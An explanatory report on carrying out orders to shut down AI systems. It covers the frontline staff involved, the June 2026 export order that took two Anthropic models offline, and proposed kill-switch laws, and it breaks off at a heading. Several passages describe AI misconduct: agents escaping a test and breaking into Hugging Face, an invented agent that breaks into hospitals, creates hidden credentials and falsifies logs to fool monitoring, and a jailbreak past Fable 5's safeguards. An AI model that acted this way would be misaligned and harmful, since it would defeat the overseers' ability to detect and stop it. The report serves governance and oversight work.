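# How AI shutdown orders are carried out: frontline discretion, compliance and reporting

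## What a shutdown order asks, and of whom

A shutdown order is an instruction, from someone with the authority to give it, to halt, seize or isolate an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Until 2026 such orders appeared mostly in scenarios. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By the end of November members of Congress and the governor of California had proposed a dedicated legal power to order an AI system shut down.

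These proposals mostly concern who may order a shutdown and on what grounds. But the order has to be carried out by frontline staff, who are engineers, technicians, network operators and sometimes police officers. The result depends on what they understand, which machines they can reach and what they are willing to do.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a 2026 white paper from Brown University by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, describes an invented case that shows how many parties a shutdown order can involve. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, trains it further for commercial cyber operations and runs it as an agent on leased machines in a colocation data centre, whose owner supplies space, power and cooling to customers who own or lease the computers inside. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates new credentials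 for itself and sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Suppose a judge orders the firm and the building's owner to stop the agent. The firm's engineers have to end its processes and cancel its credentials, including those they do not know about. The developer of the original model cannot help much, because its licence gives it no control over the altered agent or the hardware. Technicians in the building could disconnect the right racks if somebody told them which ones. If that failed, staff at several network companies could cut the building's connections, and operators at the electricity utility could cut its power. A marshal might have to deliver the order, and an inspector might come afterwards to check that the agent had stopped.

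### Halting, seizing and isolating

Halting a large language model means stopping inference, the computation by which a trained model produces its output. Engineers normally do this remotely, by ending the processes on the servers and withdrawing the model from the interface that customers use. A large service runs on many machines at once, so there is "no single plug to pull", in the words of Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A developer can halt only the copies it controls. If other copies are running on somebody else's computers, the people who control those copies have to halt them.

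Seizing means taking custody of the hardware or of the weights, the files of numbers that training produces and the model needs to run. To seize hardware, people have to enter a building, find the right machines among thousands of similar ones, and remove them or lock them away. Anyone with access to the weights can copy them, so an officer who seizes one copy cannot tell from it how many others exist.

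Isolating a system leaves it running but cuts its network connections and revokes its credentials. *The Law of Stop* (Perez 2026), a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous technologies, explains why this can work even against a system that resists. When a model is asked to send an email, it only outputs a request. A separate, ordinary program, which holds the password to the email account, sends the email. Staff can revoke the password or close the account whatever the model outputs. But they need a complete list of accounts and connections, and Colgan and colleagues note that agents in tests have already acquired credentials their operators didn't know about.

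Cutting the power halts a machine quickly but erases the contents of its working memory, which investigators may want. Pulling the network cable preserves that evidence but leaves the system running. If the order is only to "shut it down", the technician has to choose between them.

### The people who carry it out

Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses to an out-of-control AI system and name who would have to carry out each one, from the developer that monitors its own model to the utility that disconnects the site. The table below groups these parties by type of worker and adds inspectors and police. The incentives are inferred from what each employer pays its staff to do, and individuals will depart from them.

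| Frontline group | Employer | Part in a shutdown | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineers | AI company | Stop the model, revoke access | Keep the service running for customers |
| Cloud staff | Company that rents out computing | Suspend the customer's account and machines | Honour contracts, spare other customers |
| Data centre technicians | Building's owner or a contractor | Disconnect or switch off racks | Prevent outages, never touch the wrong customer's equipment |
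| Utility and network operators | Power companies, internet carriers and exchanges | Cut electricity or connections | Keep supply reliable, avoid blame for a wider failure |
| Inspectors | Government agency | Verify that the system has stopped | Reach findings that survive a challenge |
| Police | Local, state or national government | Enter, secure and seize | Stay safe and within the law |

Apart from the inspectors and police, everyone in the table spends the working day preventing outages. A shutdown order asks them to cause one.

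Companies could try to remove some of these people from the process. Axios reports that OpenAI, which overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face incident, is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". If that works, OpenAI's engineers will not have to decide in the moment whether to stop a misbehaving agent. But someone will still have to decide beforehand what counts as severe, and the procedure will reach only the machines and accounts that OpenAI controls.

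### Why workers' choices become the policy

The best-known theory of frontline work comes from political science. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) is about American teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over whether, when and how to act.

Lipsky argues that frontline workers have discretion because much of their work is too complicated to script. No police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter, and he doubts that officers would go out on the street if anyone issued such instructions. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. A welfare department's rulebook can be so long and contradictory that staff have to choose which parts to enforce.

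The people who use this freedom, Lipsky writes, have far too many cases and too little time. Their agencies' goals are vague or conflicting. Managers struggle to measure whether anyone has done the job well, and they depend on subordinates whose work they cannot closely direct. Workers develop shortcuts to get through the day. For example, an officer who breaks up a bar fight has no time to find out who started it and arrests both men. In one court that Lipsky cites, an observer found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less.

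One double arrest is a shortcut in a single case. When thousands of workers take such shortcuts every day, the shortcuts determine what citizens receive from the government, regardless of what is written in the statute. In this sense, workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out".

A housing reform in Boston shows how far staff can undermine a rule without openly refusing to follow it. In 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, the Boston Housing Authority adopted a rule to remove staff discretion. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused them would go to the bottom of the waiting list. Many employees disliked sending people to places where they did not want to live, and they worried about the elderly white tenants whom the authority had traditionally favoured.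 So they read the exceptions generously and told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, while other people's files went missing. Managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies to the central office, and the plan did not work.

Workers can also do damage by obeying. Lipsky describes police officers who embarrass a disliked superior by enforcing every parking and traffic rule to the letter. Staff who over-comply with a shutdown order, by stopping more than it requires, may have less hostile motives, but they use the same discretion.

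Economists call the general form of this difficulty a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent, here a person or firm, not software) to act on its behalf, but the agent has its own interests and knows more than the principal about what it is doing. A homeowner who hires a roofer has this problem, since few homeowners will climb up to check the work. With a shutdown order, the problem recurs at each step in a chain. A government department relies on a company, the company on a data centre's owner, and the owner on a contractor's technician working a night shift.

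The two accounts suggest different remedies. On the principal-agent view, the remedy is to change the agent's incentives with fines or bonuses, or to watch the agent more closely with audits. Lipsky thought this often misses the cause, because the gap between order and action comes from the structure of the work. A worker with no time and contradictory instructions will still improvise when the fine goes up. Similarly, a large penalty on an AI company may do very little to bring about a shutdown if its engineers do not know which machines to stop.

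Lipsky's theory fits police officers and government inspectors fairly well. It fits the others in the table less well, because engineers, technicians and network operators are mostly private employees. Lipsky attributes part of street-level workers' power to civil service rules that make them hard to dismiss, and a contractor in a data centre rarely has such protection. Private staff also answer to an employer that may oppose the order, a situation welfare clerks seldom face.

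A bigger problem for the theory is that shutdown orders are rare. Routines come from repetition, and a data centre technician may handle only one shutdown order in a career. The technician's habits will come from other work, most of it aimed at keeping machines on. Lipsky wrote that his analysis depends on the working conditions it describes, and that lawyers in an office that took only four or five cases at a time would behave differently from lawyers with a heavy load.

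Some of those conditions carry over, though for other reasons. Time is short because the incident moves fast, even if no other cases are waiting. Goals are also unclear. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Supervision is weak because an official in Washington cannot see what is running on a server and has to take the word of someone who can. Lipsky, drawing on the sociologist David Mechanic, lists expertise and command over information and tools among the sources of a subordinate's power. A senior engineer at an AI company has more of all of these than any clerk in the Boston Housing Authority had. The people carrying out a shutdown order will therefore probably have a great deal of discretion, but not the settled routines that make street-level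 behaviour predictable.

### Who may order a stop

According to Perez, no U.S. law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was an export-control measure. The main proposal to fill the gap is the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. In the press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June.

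The bill covers AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Non-commercial use is exempt. Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

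The Secretary of Homeland Security would have the power to give orders, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to determine that a covered incident had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, a system hiding from a shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary could then order any action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown.

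A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and 60 days to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A request for reconsideration does not suspend the order. Penalties can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A separate clause excuses minor violations and technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering them.

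The bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing, so it might not have covered the best-known recent case of agents escaping control, the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model. At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January.

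California is at an earlier stage. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted a panel of four experts and the state's emergency services office. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), proposes that companies develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and that the state gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a story by the news site CalMatters reprinted in Lost Coast Outpost, adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain their systems themselves. The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra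 has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

The European Union's AI Act, which is already binding, requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Organisations using such a system must suspend it when they have reason to think it presents a risk. Perez objects that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence it should rest on and when operation may resume. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had its own powers over general-purpose models, the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It can evaluate the models, fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict the models' access to the market (The Next Web, August 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*), though restricting a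 model's sale falls well short of switching off a running system.

Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding stopping requirements, and none fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when they may restart. Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal authority in cases of harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and mostly technical capacity in cases involving vehicles, robots and agents. The 80% figure may be too high, because the incident database relies heavily on news reports and reporters may not learn of a quiet intervention.

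People can have both the authority and the equipment to stop a system and still not stop it. Perez recounts the death of Steven McCluskey, who fell on an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026 and became caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, though any of them was free to do so.

### What the proposals say about carrying out the order

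The U.S. Congress bill places every duty on the covered company. It does not name an officer inside the company who must act, or protect an employee who stops the wrong system in good faith. Data centre owners, network carriers and utilities have no duties under it unless they are covered companies themselves. After receiving an order, the company must "as soon as practicable" preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it has complied, but the bill sets no limit in hours. The department must then verify the company's confirmation by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic review, which makes inspectors the only frontline group whose work the bill describes.

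California's plan deals more directly with staff in one respect. According to Lost Coast Outpost, the recommendations would extend the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, which could cover a technician who reports that a shutdown never happened. But the state would use its shutdown power when a company has refused to act, and it may then be unable to count on the company's engineers. Neither the governor's announcement nor the CalMatters story says who would carry out the shutdown instead.

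Colgan and colleagues make the same complaint about current proposals in general, which settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out that decision. In their invented case, a mid-sized firm would probably earn less than $500 million from its agent, so the federal bill would not bind it. The original model's developer might well be a covered company, but it does not control the agent. The owner of the building, whose technicians could disconnect the racks, would receive no order. The Department of Homeland Security could narrow this gap, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and every year after that. Perez would go further and create a public emergency power over the infrastructure itself, so that an order could go straight to whoever runs the machines.

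## What happened when the US ordered two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through its Project Glasswing programme. By that Friday night, Anthropic had withdrawn both models from every customer.

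The company and the administration had already clashed over who could use this class of model. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that officials first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation the White House tied to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. According to a source close to Anthropic cited in Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm once the government asked. If so, Anthropic had recently complied with a smaller, informal request, and a general policy of waiting for paperwork does not explain why it held out on 12 June.

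### Nine hours on a Friday

The June order began with a warning from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud service. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets around its safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. According to Herrera and Nolan, Jassy told Bessent he was worried about other companies' models too. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

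An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Both were still running when the deadline passed. In further calls, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and his colleagues argued that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could produce the same results, and that it exposed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems.

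At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic had to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. These terms did not require Anthropic to switch anything off, but Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance.

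The withdrawal took the rest of the evening. IsDown's copies of two official status notices, *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), give the times when Anthropic and Amazon announced it. The 10 p.m. time comes from Axios.

| Eastern time, 12 June | Event | Time since the call | Time since the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Government asks for a takedown within 90 minutes | 0 | |
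| 2:30 p.m. | Deadline passes | 1 h 30 min | |
| 5:21 p.m. | Commerce Department letter arrives | 4 h 21 min | 0 |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice of suspension | 7 h 50 min | 3 h 29 min |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posts a notice for its cloud customers | 8 h 26 min | 4 h 5 min |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | About 9 h | About 4 h 40 min |

Whether Anthropic complied quickly depends on when you start counting. The models went offline seven and a half hours after the 2:30 p.m. target officials had wanted. But Anthropic did not have a written order until nearly half of the nine hours had passed, and it then took less than five hours to comply. It is unclear how much of the evening was spent on reading the letter, further argument or engineering.

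Other companies carried out part of the order. Amazon, whose warning had set off the affair, told its cloud customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 across Copilot, its coding assistant, on the same day.

### The dispute over what officials asked for

An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5, which would put the first requests well before 1 p.m. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had heard nothing from the government about a national security threat before it received the 90-minute deadline. Axios' source at the company said the government gave no further details of the threat.

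The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then reluctantly imposed the controls. A source familiar with the administration's thinking summarised Anthropic's opening position as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue. Both sides may be describing the same calls, since an executive may see explaining why a jailbreak is minor as cooperation, while an official hears a refusal.

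The complaint about missing details needs some qualification, since Anthropic knew of the jailbreak from Amazon. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company wrote that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the directive. But it had no written explanation from the government, because the letter gave no specifics and officials had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak.

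The jailbreak may not have been the officials' only concern. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the government also suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. If that suspicion weighed heavily with officials, Anthropic spent the afternoon addressing the jailbreak and left a major concern unanswered.

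In a letter of 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick when anyone in the government had first raised concerns with Anthropic (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had sought a voluntary pause and shared the facts behind their concerns.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, faced similar questions at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it, and said the law did not require them to. His reported answers do not resolve what happened before 1 p.m., on which two anonymous accounts still conflict.

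### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

US export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not comply just by blocking internet addresses abroad, because giving access to a French engineer working in Chicago, for example, would also count as an export. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for cutting off all users: the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

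Checking passports might not have been enough to identify the users the order covered. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulations it relies on do not count lawful residents of the United States as foreign persons. Anthropic's summary of the order used the broader phrase "any foreign national". To apply the letter exactly, the company would have needed to know the immigration status of the people using a product it described as deployed to hundreds of millions, some of whom reached the model through another firm's service, such as Copilot.

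The legal instrument was poorly suited to this kind of product. Commerce has regularly used is-informed letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A chip exporter knows who its buyers are and can stop selling to one of them, whereas Anthropic's customers could start using Fable 5 without telling anyone their citizenship.

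Anthropic over-complied, stopping far more use than the letter prohibited. It did so because of the penalties, since letting a foreign user through risked prosecution, while cutting off an American meant losing some revenue and goodwill. It did leave all its other models running.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June to have the order struck down. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, its complaint argues that Anthropic "took no independent action" and merely complied under threat. This argument is persuasive for the first night but less so for the following two weeks, when Anthropic might have checked some customers by hand, beginning with the small group that used Mythos 5. But those organisations employ foreigners too, and each would have had to separate them from their colleagues.

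Taking both models offline for everyone went further than the order required, but it also gave officials what they had asked for by phone at 1 p.m. The US has no statute on halting AI systems, and export law let officials demand only that foreigners be kept out. It is not publicly known whether Lutnick expected a complete withdrawal. Still, an official who lacks the power to order a full shutdown can sometimes get one by setting a condition that the company can meet only by cutting off all users.

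The order also covered people inside Anthropic. Axios reports that many of the company's foreign-born workers need access to the models. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, an ordinary user who sends a prompt and reads the reply probably has not received an export, but employees who work directly with the weights probably have. The order therefore threatened to keep some of Anthropic's researchers away from the model when the company needed to repair its safeguards. The department took two weeks to exempt them, and did so only for Mythos 5.

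### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday, 14 June, but the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think such safeguards are impossible with present methods, so Fable 5 might never have returned if officials had kept that condition.

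The government first relaxed the order on 26 June. In a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Because the government had changed its terms, these organisations no longer had to separate their foreign employees from the rest. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 remained under the original restriction.

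On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services the next day, and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Stopping the models had taken an evening, but Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) counts 18 days offline.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to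 Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. According to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had found a number of software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

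These results support lifting the order, but they also undermine the case for having issued it. If weaker models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 kept little from attackers, and the new classifier closed a gap that was never very dangerous. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security firm Luta Security, reached a similar view early on. Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with her, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask.

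The government has said much less about its reasons. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick mentioned an evaluation of "diversion risks" (the danger that the models would end up with the wrong users) and said that appropriate safeguards were in place. Axios noted at the time that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns.

Anthropic's promises may have counted for as much as tests in the decision to lift the controls. Lutnick's letter also said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. An engineer can verify that a classifier blocks a known technique, but it is harder to judge whether a company has promised enough. The House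 members had asked what criteria would lead the department to rescind the order, and without an answer Anthropic's engineers could not know exactly what they had to fix.

### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

On the day the US first relaxed its order, OpenAI announced that it would delay the general release of its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it would release the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards broader availability and complained that government reviews of this kind were not sustainable. It released the model to the public 13 days later, on 9 July.

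No binding order required the delay. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. An executive order of 2 June 2026 had set out a voluntary process for reviewing new models and expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval.

OpenAI nevertheless did what officials asked, while Anthropic had let a 90-minute deadline pass. OpenAI's request was easier to meet. It only had to postpone a launch, so no customer lost a service and no cloud provider had to withdraw one. It also had two weeks to see what happened to a company that argued. One person told Axios after the June order that companies "will not screw with the White House". Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary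 process. OpenAI's reasoning is not public, but its delay is weak evidence that firms will comply when they have nothing to fear from refusing.

### How much the June order can prove

Anthropic publicly disputed the order's factual basis but complied within hours. The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", though Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible. Evidently, a written order with penalties attached can make a large company comply for a few weeks even if the order is not legally secure.

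But few operators would be as easy to give orders to as Anthropic. The government knew whom to write to. The company was valued at $965 billion and had filed to go public, and Bove observes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the offering. Anthropic also accepts in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe models. A small firm with no federal business and an owner determined to keep operating would have much less to lose, and the June episode doesn't show how its engineers would respond.

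The shutdown was also technically simple. Anthropic controlled access to the models, either directly or through cloud companies that did as it asked, so it only had to withdraw that access. Nobody had to track down leaked copies of the weights, seize hardware or outmanoeuvre a resisting system.

Finally, the stop lasted only 18 days in June, and Anthropic worked throughout to end it. Its staff could treat the withdrawal as an interruption and prepare for the restart. An order meant to last for years would require people to keep a valuable system off while customers and investors pressed for its return, and we can't tell from this case how long they would do so.

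## How an order weakens as it passes from hand to hand

The June order went from the Commerce Secretary to Anthropic and a few other companies. An order to stop an AI agent running on somebody else's hardware would have to pass through more people, most of whom would know nothing about the agent.

### Five people and twelve things to get right

Suppose an official at a national cybersecurity agency has the kind of emergency power that Perez proposes and can give orders directly to the owner of a colocation data centre. A customer in the building is running an agent that has begun to break into other companies' networks. Late one evening, the official orders the owner to isolate the agent. The table below follows this invented order down to the person who pulls the cables. The failures in the last column are plausible guesses.

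| Person | Receives | Decides | Passes on | What can easily go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Evidence of break-ins, traced to the building | Whom to order, and what to ask for | A written order naming the customer | The order names the firm that runs the agent, but another firm rents the space |
| Company lawyer | The order | Whether it is genuine and binding, and the least it requires | An email to operations | The email waits until morning, or leaves out the reason for the hurry |
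| Operations manager | A request to "isolate" a customer | Which racks and connections are the customer's, and who else uses them | A work ticket with rack numbers | The company's records are out of date |
| Shift lead | The ticket | Who does the job, and when | A spoken instruction | The job waits behind a cooling alarm |
| Technician | A rack number and a verb | Which cables to pull | A closed ticket | One of two connections stays plugged in |

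Twelve things have to go right for the order to work. The official has to pick the right company and write an order that its staff can act on. The lawyer has to see the order that evening, accept it as genuine and send it on. The operations manager has to understand what "isolate" means here, find out which racks are the customer's and work out whether anyone else depends on the same equipment. The shift lead has to put the job ahead of others and give it to someone with access to the room. The technician has to find the racks and disconnect them completely.

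If each of the twelve steps has a 95% chance of going right, independently of the others, the order succeeds only about 54% of the time (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54). In general, the probability that n such steps all succeed is p^n, where p is the probability that each one does. The 95% is an assumption, but not a pessimistic one.

Retries make the chain much more reliable. If staff can try each step twice, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Each step then succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds about 97% of the time.

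Retries take little time. If an order passes through twelve ten-minute steps, each with a 5% chance of failure, it needs 0.6 retries on average, which adds about six minutes to a two-hour job. But nobody can retry a step until someone notices that it failed. The official will soon notice if the lawyer never replies, but if the technician leaves one connection plugged in and closes the ticket, the operations manager may believe for days that the agent is isolated.

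### Seventy agreements in Oakland

*Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, made this kind of calculation famous. The book studies a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had $23 million to spend on public works there, including a hangar that the Port of Oakland would build and lease to an airline. In return, the airline was supposed to hire the long-term unemployed. Officials promised 3,000 jobs, but about six years later the agency had spent some $10 million and the project had created fewer than 100.

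O'Toole (2011) recounts in *The EDA in Oakland* that money was available for the project, local people seemed to favour it and there was little open conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes of failure were "of a prosaic and everyday character". Too many parties had to give their approval and then stick to what they had agreed. A plan to train workers, for example, needed approval from the airline, the Economic Development Administration, units of two other federal departments and a state agency. They negotiated for nearly two years before one of the federal departments vetoed the plan.

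Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements, or "clearances", that the project needed. If each had a 95% chance of being reached, the chance of reaching all 70 would be below 3%. Even at 99% each, it would be slightly less than half.

| Chance that each step succeeds | 12 steps | 12 steps, one retry each | 70 steps | 70 steps, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 89% | 0.06% | 49% |
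| 95% | 54% | 97% | 3% | 84% |
| 99% | 89% | 99.9% | 49% | 99% |

Odds this bad would make it hard to explain why any federal programme succeeds. Elinor Bowen replied in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) that the people running a programme keep asking when a party refuses, as the retry columns show. They also package several approvals together, build momentum so that one agreement makes the next more likely, and reduce what they ask for.

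The official in the data centre case could use all of these tactics. A single call with the lawyer, the operations manager and the shift lead might settle their eight steps at once, leaving five steps in the chain and a 77% chance of success without any retries. Momentum could also help. If the lawyer's approval makes everyone after them take the order more seriously, so that the last seven steps each succeed 99% of the time, the chance of success rises from 54% to 72%. Asking for less is riskier. The official could drop a demand for the customer's credentials and ask only for disconnected cables, but an agent that has already copied itself elsewhere would survive the smaller order.

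Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, criticised the original calculation more severely, finding that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of how programmes are carried out. Many of the parties in Oakland could also refuse and had no common boss, whereas four of the five people in the invented data centre chain work for one company, which has to obey a valid order. But the Oakland project could survive a delay of several months, while an agent may need only a few hours to do its damage. The percentages are more useful for comparing a long chain with a short one than for predicting how often a real order would succeed.

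### When one step affects another

The p^n formula holds only if the steps are independent, and they rarely are. The error can go in either direction.

A chain is more reliable than the formula implies when its steps succeed for the same reason. If the data centre's chief executive phones everyone and tells them to drop what they are doing, the lawyer, the manager and the shift lead will probably all act quickly. In the extreme case, where a single fact decides all twelve steps, the whole chain has the same 95% chance of success as one step.

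Retries help much less, however, when failures have lasting causes. If the company's records list the wrong rack, a second technician will go to the same wrong rack. Suppose half of all failures are like this. A retry can fix only the other half, so each step succeeds at most 97.5% of the time and the chain about 74%, well short of 97%. In a case invented by Colgan and colleagues, an agent sends its operator falsified logs. This could cause the same kind of failure, because everyone who checks would see the same false data.

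People can also make each other less careful. A lawyer who expects the operations manager to check the customer's name may not check it, while the manager assumes the lawyer already has. An early delay can also push the remaining steps into the small hours, when fewer staff are on site. In such cases even 54% is too high.

### When the order arrives but asks for less

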